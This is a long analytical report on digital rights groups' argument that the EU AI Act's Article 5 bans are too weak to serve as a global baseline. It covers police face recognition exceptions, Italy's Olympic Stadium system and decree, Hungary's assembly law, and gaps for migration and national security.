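# Digital rights groups' case that the EU AI Act's bans are too weak to be a global baseline

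## What the groups asked for and what the AI Act bans

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 European Union law governing AI systems sold or used in the EU. Its Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and some people treat that list as a starting point for worldwide limits on AI. European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, Amnesty International and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition think the list sets a bad precedent because of its exceptions for police, migration and national security. They want a worldwide ban on biometric mass surveillance, their term for tracking or singling out people in public by their faces or bodies without individual suspicion.

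EDRi is a Brussels-based network of non-profit organisations. Ten groups from seven countries founded it in Berlin in 2002, and by 2022 it had more than 40 members. Access Now is an international organisation that campaigns for digital rights. In 2020 EDRi began coordinating civil society groups that hoped to influence the coming AI law, a coalition member recalled in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*.

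#ProtectNotSurveil grew out of that work in February 2023, to press the case of migrants and racialised people. Access Now launched the coalition's website on 9 February together with EDRi, the Refugee Law Lab and PICUM, a network that works for undocumented migrants. The coalition wanted lawmakers to ban four things: forecasting tools that authorities use to prevent migration, automated risk assessment and profiling, "lie detectors" and other technology that claims to read emotions, and face recognition or similar identification at borders and around detention facilities. Amnesty International later joined.

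### How face recognition works

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and compares it with stored templates. In verification, the software uses a single stored template to check that someone is the expected person, as when a phone checks for its owner's face or an airport gate compares a traveller with the chip in their passport. In identification, it searches many templates, such as those in a police watchlist or a national identity database, to find out who the person is.

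In *Remote biometric identification* (2023), EDRi accepted most verification and even some identification. In its example, airport passengers enrol at home and then step up to a kiosk, which scans only the person standing there. If the airport instead hangs cameras from the ceiling to flag anyone who has not enrolled, the cameras scan everybody. The second system is remote biometric identification, which means identifying someone at a distance by comparing their face or another bodily trait with a database. The Act's definition adds that the person takes no active part.

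Much of the groups' case depends on the fact that police looking for one person with a remote system have to scan every passer-by. EDRi concluded from this that no remote system can be targeted at an individual. The lawmakers instead treated the person sought, not the crowd, as the target. Where the Act lets police identify people live, they may do so only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Both sides understand the technology correctly, but they disagree about whether a scan that matches nothing is already a serious intrusion on the person scanned.

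The ban covers only real-time identification, which happens live or with a minor delay, though the Act sets no number of minutes. Retrospective identification happens later, on stored images. EDRi saw no difference between the two in human rights terms. It described retrospective use as far more common and thought it could be worse, since it lets an authority work out where someone went and whom they met over weeks or months. This is one of the groups' better arguments, because a ban on live matching alone leaves recorded footage open to search, and that footage usually holds more about a person than one live match does.

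Two other techniques come up throughout the debate. Biometric categorisation uses people's bodily traits to sort them into groups, such as by ethnicity or gender. Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions from faces, voices or other bodily data.

### The Reclaim Your Face initiative

The groups' most formal request was a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition by which EU nationals ask the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, to propose a new one. Reclaim Your Face, the campaign that ran the initiative, explains the rules in *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* Organisers need a million signatures, normally within twelve months, and must reach a minimum number in at least seven countries. If they succeed, the Commission has to meet them and give an official reply, but it does not have to propose a law.

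The organisers first applied in October 2020. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), the Commission objected because they had also asked it to issue a recommendation, launch infringement procedures and carry out research, and an initiative can ask only for legislation. The organisers amended the text, attached a draft law, and obtained registration on 7 January 2021.

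The registered text called for a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics" that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. The ban would have applied to companies as well as public bodies, and covered development and trials as well as routine use. In an annex, the organisers asked more specifically for EU law to prohibit biometric identification and profiling in publicly accessible spaces, including online.

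That wording is somewhat ambiguous. A ban on "indiscriminate" uses might allow targeted ones, and the objectives covered systems only "insofar as" they could interfere with rights unnecessarily or disproportionately. The groups soon removed the ambiguity. EDRi (2021) asked for a ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces "for any purpose", and in its 2023 guide it rejected every exception, comparing even a small one to a hole drilled in a bucket. Amnesty International (2023) said that no technical or other fix could reconcile the technology with human rights law.

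The initiative fell far short of the million signatures it needed. The Commission extended the collection period because of the pandemic, so it ran from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) gives the organisers' own count as "almost 80 thousand", about 8 per cent of the target. Nearly 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany. The organisers pointed out that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media, which a privacy campaign could hardly buy. That is a fair explanation for the low count, but the count still isn't evidence of mass support.

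The campaign did better with institutions. In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, called for a ban. The European Parliament also called for one in a non-binding report that October, and by May 2022 both members steering the AI Act through Parliament supported it. Reclaim Your Face counted all of this among its successes. It deserves some of the credit, but perhaps not all, because the Supervisor had called for a halt to automated recognition in public spaces before anyone signed the campaign's initiative. The initiative's annex quoted that call.

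### What Article 5 forbids

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans the riskiest uses, which the Act calls prohibited practices. The next tier, high-risk systems, is allowed subject to duties such as testing, documentation, human oversight and registration. The remaining systems have transparency duties or none. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as high-risk, so uses of these systems that are not banned can still be regulated. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of annual turnover, according to AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025).

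The AI Act lists its bans in ten lettered points, as shown in the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission counts nine prohibited practices because it puts the two newest points, (ba) and (bb), under one heading. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), written for the European Audiovisual Observatory, gave 2 December 2026 as the date those two were due to apply.

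| Point | Prohibited practice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Distorting people's behaviour by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only where significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Only where significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| (ba) | Generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Binds providers only if this is the system's purpose, or a foreseeable result that they failed to guard against; binds users only if they seek such material |
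| (bb) | Generating child sexual abuse material | Same limits as (ba), plus any "without right" defence in national law |
| (c) | Social scoring from behaviour or personal characteristics | Only where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
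| (e) | Building face recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV | Only untargeted scraping |
| (f) | Inferring emotions in workplaces and education | Exempts medical and safety uses; does not reach other settings |
| (g) | Biometric categorisation to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Exempts labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, and categorisation in law enforcement |
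| (h) | Real-time identification by police in publicly accessible spaces | Exempts searches for certain victims and missing persons, serious threats, and suspects in listed crimes |

Point (h) comes closest to what the campaign asked for, but it is narrow even before the exceptions. It bans the use of a live system but not its sale, whereas points (d) to (g) ban both. EDRi's proposed amendment would have stopped companies from marketing such systems at all. The table includes no ban on retrospective identification. It also includes no ban on identification by anyone other than law enforcement, so a supermarket or a town council that scans faces does not breach Article 5(1)(h). Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes from the whole Act.

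The supermarket is still bound by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act leaves in place. The GDPR prohibits the processing of biometric data in principle, with exceptions. In 2022 the Italian and Greek data protection authorities each used it to fine Clearview AI, a company that built a face-search database from pictures on the web, €20 million. EDRi replied that many operators rely on the exceptions and that authorities end up "chasing after them". Both points seem right. Regulators can use the GDPR to punish an operator after a system appears, but an explicit ban would spare them from arguing each case afresh.

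### How the biometric ban changed between 2021 and 2025

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 prohibited four practices. Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, slides that a Commission official presented to national governments, listed them as subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time identification for law enforcement. The Reclaim Your Face campaign first responded in *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation*, calling the ban on real-time identification "a step in the right direction". EDRi later objected that this ban covered only real-time use and only police, and that its exceptions were so wide that authorities could treat them as a "blueprint" for the surveillance the ban was meant to prevent.

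The Council and Parliament, which had to agree on the law, then moved in opposite directions. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled on a position that EDRi thought weaker than the draft, with Germany dissenting. Two parliamentary committees endorsed wider bans in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament adopted them on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The centre-right European People's Party had tried at the last minute to overturn the biometric provisions.

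Parliament's version came close to what the groups wanted. It banned real-time identification in public spaces and dropped the Commission's exceptions. It also banned retrospective identification, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's authorisation. The Benton Institute's *European Parliament takes steps towards regulation of artificial intelligence* lists further bans on biometric categorisation by traits such as gender and citizenship status, on predictive policing based on location or past criminal behaviour, and on emotion recognition by police and border authorities. But Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* criticises the text for adding nothing to protect migrants from surveillance.

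Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the final version in private. On 8 December 2023, during the last session, 70 civil society groups and 34 experts published a letter, reproduced in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), urging the negotiators to reject attempts to legalise "dangerous and discriminatory police AI". The final deal gave up much of what Parliament had voted for. It restored exceptions to the ban on live identification, and it regulated retrospective identification, which Parliament had voted to ban almost entirely. The ban on emotion recognition still covered workplaces and schools but no longer covered police and border use. The categorisation ban no longer covered gender or citizenship status, and location-based predictive policing stayed legal.

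Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 and it entered into force that August. The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission issued guidelines on interpreting them, which are not binding, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page.

The outcome is a defeat measured against the petition, but the groups have more to show when it is compared with the April 2021 draft. The list that took effect in 2025 had eight banned practices, up from four in the draft. The additions (crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation) all had counterparts in the text Parliament voted for in June 2023. Social Europe called that vote the culmination of years of work by about 80 groups in the Reclaim Your Face campaign. The ban on social scoring now covers private companies as well as public authorities. The campaign's link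 to the scraping ban is fairly direct. Several of its member groups filed complaints against Clearview AI in five countries in May 2021, and AlgorithmWatch names that company as an example of what the new ban covers. Nobody can show how many of these bans Parliament would have added without the groups.

The groups' verdicts on the result differ in emphasis. On the day of the final parliamentary vote, #ProtectNotSurveil complained in a statement (EDRi, *#ProtectNotSurveil*, 2024) that the bans did not extend to migration, and called the separate treatment of police, migration and security authorities a "dangerous precedent". Seven weeks later, EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) described the biometric bans as "full of holes". But the EU had accepted, despite opposition from industry and conservative lawmakers, that some uses of AI are incompatible with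 a democratic society and should be banned by law. EDRi thought this acceptance could itself set "an important global precedent".

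## Police face recognition: how the exceptions work

Article 5(1)(h) lets police identify people in public in real time for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The third is to look for a suspect, if the crime is listed in the Act's Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

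Annex II lists 16 types of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime, sabotage and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the others. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) describes the terrorism exception as covering an imminent threat, but the Act requires only a "genuine and foreseeable" one. Police could probably argue that most big events in a capital city face such a threat.

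### The steps before and after a live search

Before police can use the exceptions in Article 5, their country must pass a law that permits some or all of the three uses and sets out how police request, obtain and account for an authorisation. The country must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting those rules. A country that passes no such law keeps the full ban, and any country may set stricter limits than the Act does.

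The force must then carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and how staff will supervise it. It must also register the system in an EU database, though police entries go into a section closed to the public. In an emergency the force may register later, but it still needs the assessment.

Each use requires advance approval from a court or an independent administrative authority. That body must find, on objective evidence, that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to a set time, a set area and the people sought. In urgent cases police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete all data and results. The Act sets no deadline for the decision.

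After using face recognition, the force notifies the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. Both report every year to the Commission, which publishes the combined figures. Police may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

These conditions are demanding enough that a police force following them all would run few live searches. They restrict whom police may look for and when, but they don't limit how many passers-by the cameras scan.

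### Searching stored images

The rules for retrospective identification, in Article 26(10), are much looser. Police may search for someone suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, however minor. They need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, but it may come from an administrative authority that isn't independent, as long as a court can review its decisions.

Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop's camera records a theft, for example, an officer can run the thief's face through a police database without asking anyone. Police presumably want the technology most often for identifying unknown faces, so the exemption may cover much of its everyday use.

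The Act forbids untargeted retrospective searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person. Police therefore cannot search footage out of curiosity. The rule gives less protection to people at a demonstration where somebody has broken a window, because footage of the whole crowd then has a link to a crime.

The rules became weaker after the political deal of December 2023. When Parliament announced the deal, it said retrospective searches would be limited to people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", but the phrase in the final text is "a criminal offence". This removed the main difference between the compromise and ordinary police practice. Padella (2026) points out in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* that the remaining safeguards are not yet binding, because they belong to the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027.

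### Sorting people and reading their emotions

The ban on biometric categorisation exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Act's preamble gives the harmless example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour. But the exemption doesn't mention hair or eyes, and a police force could read it as permission to sort faces by apparent ethnicity. Italy soon used the exemption in Article 7 of its draft decree on policing, which dealt with labelling and categorising biometric data. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, counted this among the draft's most sensitive points.

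The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. Police may therefore use AI to try to read a suspect's emotions, although they may not use it on their own officers at work except for medical or safety reasons. The same gap exists at borders. The duty to tell people that a system is analysing them does not apply where the law permits police to use such a system against crime.

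The Act's preamble justifies the ban on emotion recognition by citing the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power between employers and staff or schools and pupils. Both reasons support the groups' case, because software that misreads employees will also misread detainees, and the imbalance of power is surely greater in a police station.

### Cameras everywhere, and the short delay

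EDRi and its allies also object more generally that an exception for rare emergencies justifies permanent equipment. If police are to find a kidnapped child within hours, the cameras, matching software and database of faces must be in place before the kidnapping. Once they are, only legal rules prevent wider use. Police can reply that they don't need a permanent network, because they can park a van with cameras where they expect a suspect and drive it away afterwards. That works for a planned operation, but less well for a missing person who could be anywhere, the case politicians tend to mention first.

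The groups also argue that police can avoid the ban on live face recognition by waiting briefly. To prevent this, the Act's definition of real-time identification includes "limited short delays". The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a delay becomes significant, at the latest, once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. That might take two hours for a football crowd, but it could take a minute at a station entrance. The looser rules then apply, so the loophole does exist in the places with the most passers-by.

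### Rome's Olympic Stadium

The face recognition system that ran at Rome's Olympic Stadium from 2021 to 2025 is relevant to both objections. *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026), written for the investigative outlet IrpiMedia, reconstructs how it worked from unpublished inspection reports. Cameras at the entrances took seven photographs of each spectator, which the system kept for seven days with the name, date and place of birth, and seat number from the ticket. After a crime, an operator could upload a picture of the person sought, and the software returned the closest matches from the crowd.

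Italy's data protection authority had approved a narrower system in 2016. It did not inspect the newer one until August 2024, three years after it was installed. At a second inspection, in January 2025, the authority found stored faces from two Lazio matches in the previous few days. In March the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate that the technology complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the authority told the ministry that it had been using the cameras "in the continued absence of an adequate legal basis" and demanded that it stop. The ministry switched the system off the next day.

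It is still unclear whether the software made a biometric template of every spectator at the gate or only searched the photographs after a crime. A public document from 2021 called the product "real-time", but the stadium's operator told inspectors that the version in use did not work live.

The stadium is good evidence for the groups' point about infrastructure, since the equipment came first and ran for four years without a proper legal basis. The case also shows that ordinary data protection law can stop such a system, even if slowly. The AI Act's ban on live police use had applied for almost four months by then, but the authority objected to the missing legal basis.

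### Italy's decree

The Italian government then set out to write a legal basis. On 24 June, it sent Parliament a draft decree, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (Camera dei Deputati, 2026), to bring Italian law on policing and liability into line with the AI Act. Article 8 of the draft largely repeated the Act's exceptions for live identification. The controversial Article 10 would have let police systems turn the face of everyone at "sensitive" places and events, such as matches, concerts and demonstrations, into biometric data and keep it for seven days in case somebody committed a crime.

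The government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were separate stages, and that recognition would happen only after an offence. The data protection authority replied in an opinion of 14 July that the draft "does not comply" with the AI Act. It wanted the text to state explicitly that analysis could happen only after a crime, and it found the definition of sensitive places too broad, according to Magenta.

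On 30 July a European Commission spokesperson called live identification in public "a clear prohibition" with strictly limited exceptions. The warning mattered politically, but it concerned live identification, whereas the disputed storage was for later searches, which the Act restricts much less.

The cabinet approved a changed text on 4 August. According to Rijtano, who relies on agency reports, the new Article 10 still lets cameras photograph everyone who enters and lets police keep the pictures for seven days. But it bars any system from converting the faces into biometric data until someone has committed a crime. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) adds that police may switch on recognition only to identify people already under suspicion. They must build a separate database for live searches and delete it when the authorisation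 expires.

The decree is now in force. The government had not yet published it when Rijtano's article appeared on 9 September. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the official gazette published it on 15 September as legislative decree no. 160, and it took effect on 30 September. The next day, the trade site Biometric Update ran a report by McConvey (2026), *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. The headline is right about the legal power, but there is no public confirmation that Italian police have run a live search under the decree, and the stadium system was still off in early September.

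Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree, describes rules close to those of the stadium system. At certain places and events, police may link face images to the identity data on people's tickets, run face recognition after an offence, and keep the data for seven days before the system automatically deletes it. An anonymous source told Rijtano that the decree was meant to fill the legal gap at the stadium.

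Reports differ on who authorises a live search. Il Post, citing the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reported that police would apply to the public prosecutor. It said that in urgent cases police have 24 hours to ask and the prosecutor another 24 to decide, so police could scan a public place for two days before anyone approved it. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto* (2026) reported a double check by prosecutor and judge. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said the two would share the task but did not explain how. Summaries of the published decree mention only "the judicial authority", a term that in Italy includes prosecutors.

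The Act requires a judicial or independent authority to approve live searches, and a prosecutor is a party to the case. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone records. If Italy's decree lets prosecutors alone authorise live searches, someone will probably challenge it on that ground.

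Both sides can use the Italian case. The groups can say that the exceptions encouraged Italy to authorise live police searches, since the Act allows them only where a national law provides for them, and Italy passed one. Antigone, an Italian prisoners' rights organisation, made this argument about the draft, writing that it would implement European police exemptions that digital rights groups had opposed. If the ban had been complete, the government would have had no exemptions to implement in Article 8.

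Defenders of the Act can answer that its limits helped narrow the decree within six weeks. The data protection authority checked the draft against the Act, the Commission publicly supported the ban, and the government gave way on the draft's most extreme provision. Before the decree, Italy had no detailed rules for the stadium, and as late as March 2025 its interior minister was assuring the Senate that everything was in order. The Act also probably didn't create the government's wish for face recognition, which the interior ministry had been using in Rome long before.

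The second argument seems stronger on live identification than on stored images. Italy gave up the advance database of templates, which makes secret or casual searching harder. But the pictures and names of everyone who attends stay on file for a week, and software can turn a photograph into a template in moments. The Act did little to prevent this, because EU lawmakers chose to regulate retrospective searches instead of banning them.

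### Hungary's assembly law

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. Parliament also allowed police to use face recognition for all petty offences, including attending a banned assembly, which carries a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official identity photographs.

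Attending a march is not close to any of the crimes listed in Annex II, so live identification would plainly breach the Act. The legality of the Hungarian system therefore depends partly on how fast it works. EDRi and other rights groups argued that police could get results quickly enough for it to count as live. If they are wrong, the same search a few hours later falls under the looser rules, though the difference would matter little to a marcher who is fined. Most estimates put the crowd that marched on 28 June 2025 above 100,000, and the police announced afterwards that they would not fine participants. The threat of identification could still have kept other people at home.

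Italy at least requires some official to authorise a live search, and it uses stored images to find crime suspects. Hungary applied face recognition to people just for peacefully attending an event, which makes it the better example of what the groups fear.

### The police case and the accuracy argument

The case for police use is simple and persuades many people. Rosti (2026), in *IA e riconoscimento facciale, Italia Stato di polizia?*, a column defending the Italian decree, calls it absurd to be scandalised when the state helps police identify wanted people and serious suspects. The best operational evidence comes from London, where the AI Act does not apply. According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition for the year to September 2025, the force deployed its cameras 203 times and scanned more than 3 million faces. The system produced 2,077 alerts, ten of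 them false, and officers made 962 arrests.

Early trials were easier for the groups to criticize. University of Essex researchers who studied the same force's tests in 2019 could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Critics who still rely on figures like that are using outdated evidence.

Small differences in the error rate have large effects when police scan a crowd for very few people. At a trade fair in June 2026, a manager from the surveillance company Sio showed a picture of the Olympic Stadium in Rome and said that the system had identified 22,000 people "to find five targets". Sio's corporate group later told Rijtano that this was a 2014 test and that nobody had identified the whole crowd. The calculation below uses the manager's numbers, but it is hypothetical and doesn't describe how that test performed. It multiplies 22,000 by the error rate and assumes that the system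 detects all five targets.

| Illustration: false alerts per face scanned | Expected false alerts among 22,000 people | Share of all alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.2 | 96% |
| 1 in 300,000 (roughly the London rate) | under 0.1 | 99% |

Officers would stop about four innocent people for every target at the first rate, and usually none at the second. The error rate depends on how close a match the operators demand and on the size of the watchlist, so a country that looked for more people would get more false alerts. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the London software in 2023 and found, at one setting, about one false alert per 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 people, but one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.

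Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to prove that the software is biased, but they are a reason to keep checking. The London figures come from broader use than the AI Act would allow, since the force's watchlists include people wanted for offences well outside Annex II. The same cameras would probably lead to fewer arrests under the Act's rules.

Even so, accuracy is no longer a good reason for a total ban, and the groups' main objection never depended on it. A perfectly accurate system still checks everyone, and it is better at following a journalist or an organiser than an inaccurate one. Francesco Paolo Micozzi, a lawyer whom Rijtano interviewed, gives the examples of gay pride events, religious gatherings and union meetings. Identifying the people who attend reveals their sexual orientation, beliefs or union membership, and some will stay away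 if they think the police might identify them. The Digital Human Rights Network, an Italian coalition that includes Amnesty International's Italian section, fears that police will extend the face recognition they tried in stadiums to public squares.

How serious this is depends heavily on what happens to the data of people who match nobody. The London system deletes their templates at once. Storing faces and ticket details for a week, as in Rome, is more intrusive even if nobody ever searches them, because the police or an intruder could. The AI Act nevertheless applies its strictest rules to live scanning, which can discard a stranger's face within seconds, and looser ones to later searches, which require stored pictures.

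## Migration, national security and exports: where the bans do not reach

The groups complain that most of the bans never applied to borders, national security or exports, whereas the police exceptions at least limit a ban that exists. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition makes this complaint most fully in *A dangerous precedent*, its statement of March 2024. Later critics have repeated most of the statement's claims, though some of these fit the legal text better than others.

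### Risk scores and lie detectors

Article 5 contains no general exemption for border or asylum authorities, so the coalition was too sweeping when it wrote that the Act's prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context". One of the bans may protect migrants better than it protects crime suspects, because the ban on biometric categorisation exempts law enforcement but not asylum offices. An asylum office is therefore barred from using software that is supposed to infer from an applicant's face whether he is gay or Christian. The coalition's case is stronger on its two main examples, risk assessment and emotion recognition.

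Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions of crime, but border authorities mostly want to predict other things. ETIAS is the EU's scheme for authorising visits by people who don't need a visa, and the Visa Information System holds data on those who do. According to *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a report for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, both will use algorithms to judge whether an applicant poses a "security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk". On the usual reading, predicting that someone might overstay a visa or carry a disease does not count as predicting a crime.

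In December 2024 the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition tried to close this gap by asking the Commission to interpret the ban on crime prediction as covering migration risk scores wherever irregular status, or being a risk to public security, counts as criminal activity. Several EU countries do punish irregular entry or stay, but this reading would make the same ETIAS score legal or illegal depending on each country's criminal law. The ban also applies only to predictions based solely on a profile, and ETIAS also checks applicants against police and migration databases.

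The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so it does not stop border guards from using software that claims to detect lies. The best-known example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ended in 2019, in which an animated border guard questioned volunteers while software looked for signs of lying in their faces. Because it was a trial, it is weak evidence that travellers face such tools today. Lawmakers did have them in mind, though, because the Act lists "polygraphs or similar tools" among the high-risk systems for migration. The listing applies only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other law, so it doesn't legalise a lie detector that another law forbids.

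The ban in Article 5(1)(h) also doesn't cover live face recognition at border crossings, because the Act's preamble doesn't count border control areas as publicly accessible spaces. At a November 2023 meeting, Greece's ambassador "demanded an explicit exclusion" for prisons and border zones, according to minutes obtained by journalists at Investigate Europe.

### Which migration tools count as high-risk

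The coalition also claimed that the list of high-risk systems leaves out "biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners, or forecasting tools", but the list does include biometric identification systems. Annex III, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers remote biometric identification in general, as well as any system that migration, asylum or border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except to verify travel documents. A fingerprint system that finds out who an asylum seeker is would probably be high-risk, while one that only compares a traveller's fingerprint with the chip in their passport would not.

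The coalition is right that the Act leaves a gap on migration forecasting. Annex III covers risk assessments of individuals, but not predictions of how many people will arrive at a border and where. A government could use such a forecast to prepare beds, or to send patrols that push people back before they can claim asylum. The Act's high-risk duties apply to neither use. The coalition wanted a ban where forecasts help with pushbacks, which are already illegal. That ban would be hard to enforce because the same software serves both purposes, but forecasting should still be subject to some testing or oversight.

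European Civic Forum's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) also objects that a provider can decide that its own system poses no significant risk, even if Annex III lists it. Parliament's legal service likewise warned in an internal paper of a "high level of subjectivity left to companies". Providers can use this loophole for tools that do preparatory work, such as sorting documents, but not for traveller risk scores, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

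### What border agencies use and what they plan

Jones and Lanneau worked largely from documents they obtained through access requests, and they acknowledge that they found "no smoking guns". Their report is useful partly because it separates working systems from ideas in consultants' studies. The table sets some of their findings from early 2025 beside the legal position.

| Use of AI | Status in early 2025 | Position under the AI Act |
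|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at borders | Sweden had tested it at some borders | High-risk, unless it only verifies travel documents |
| Risk profiles of people applying for visas or ETIAS authorisation | eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, was building the tools | High-risk |
| Dialect recognition to help identify asylum seekers' nationality | The EU Asylum Agency was developing a tool | High-risk if officials use it to examine asylum claims |
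| Monitoring how well individual migrants integrate | An idea in studies for EU institutions, with no known use | Not listed by name |
| Assigning asylum seekers to detention centres | An idea in studies for EU institutions, with no known use | High-risk if it scores the risk a person poses |

The traveller profiles matter most because they will affect millions of people. The last two rows show how much the law might permit, but they are not evidence of harm. None of the five uses is clearly prohibited, which supports the coalition's view that the bans do not cover most of what border agencies want to do with AI.

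### The closed register

Public authorities that use high-risk systems normally have to register them in a public EU database. Under Article 49(4), police, migration, asylum and border authorities register theirs in a "secure non-public section" instead and supply less information, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49* shows. The Commission and national supervisors can still see these entries, so the coalition was not strictly correct to call this an exemption from registration. According to European Civic Forum, these authorities also don't have to publish the summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment.

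The coalition predicted that it would be "impossible" for journalists and affected people to learn where authorities use AI. Jones and Lanneau have since shown that it is possible, but they needed hundreds of pages of internal documents to do it. Most of the supervisors who can read the closed section of the EU database are data protection authorities, which the two researchers describe as short of money and staff.

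Police and border forces have a fair reason to hide how a system works, because smugglers and criminals could learn to evade it, but they have much less reason to hide that it exists. The EU publishes the law that provides for profiling in ETIAS, presumably without undermining the scheme. A public entry with the system's name, purpose and operator would do the authorities little harm, so the register is one of the easiest gaps to fix.

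### The delay for EU databases

The coalition wrote that AI in the EU's large migration databases need not comply with the Act until 2030, while Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* gives "at least 2031". Both dates refer to the deadline in Article 111(1), which requires AI components in place before 2 August 2027 to comply by 31 December 2030. The article covers ETIAS, the Visa Information System, Eurodac (which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints) and the Schengen Information System (which holds police and border alerts).

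Statewatch's press release applied its date to national authorities too, but the amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. Migration systems that enter service after 2 December 2027 get no grace period, and neither do older ones whose design changes significantly.

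The bans have covered these databases since February 2025, because the delay in Article 111(1) applies "without prejudice" to Article 5. Jones and Lanneau are therefore wrong to call the delay a "total exemption" from the law. Still, the bans help travellers little, since they don't reach ordinary migration risk scores. The delay suspends the high-risk duties, which would have applied to those scores. Officials could profile travellers for years before the Act requires anyone to test the software for errors or bias. The regulation that set up ETIAS does already forbid risk indicators based on race or religion, and it requires a national official to review an application before refusing it.

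The researchers also object that the Act gives no rights to people outside the EU, where most visa and ETIAS applicants are. An applicant in Lagos cannot use the Act to demand an explanation of a decision that relied on AI, though Jones and Lanneau accept that data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may provide one. Statewatch went further in its press release, claiming that the Act will give such people no protection. But the authority running the system is in the EU, so it must eventually meet the Act's standards wherever the applicant lives.

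### The national-security exclusion

The exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on a system's purpose, not its user, so it can cover a police force or a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. The coalition called this a blanket exemption for "any activity they deem relevant" to national security.

The Act's national security exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a system that serves both national security and ordinary policing falls under the Act, and so does a national security system that police borrow for a criminal investigation. However, the Act neither defines national security nor requires anyone to check a government's use of the label, so a government could apply the label too broadly for a long time without being noticed.

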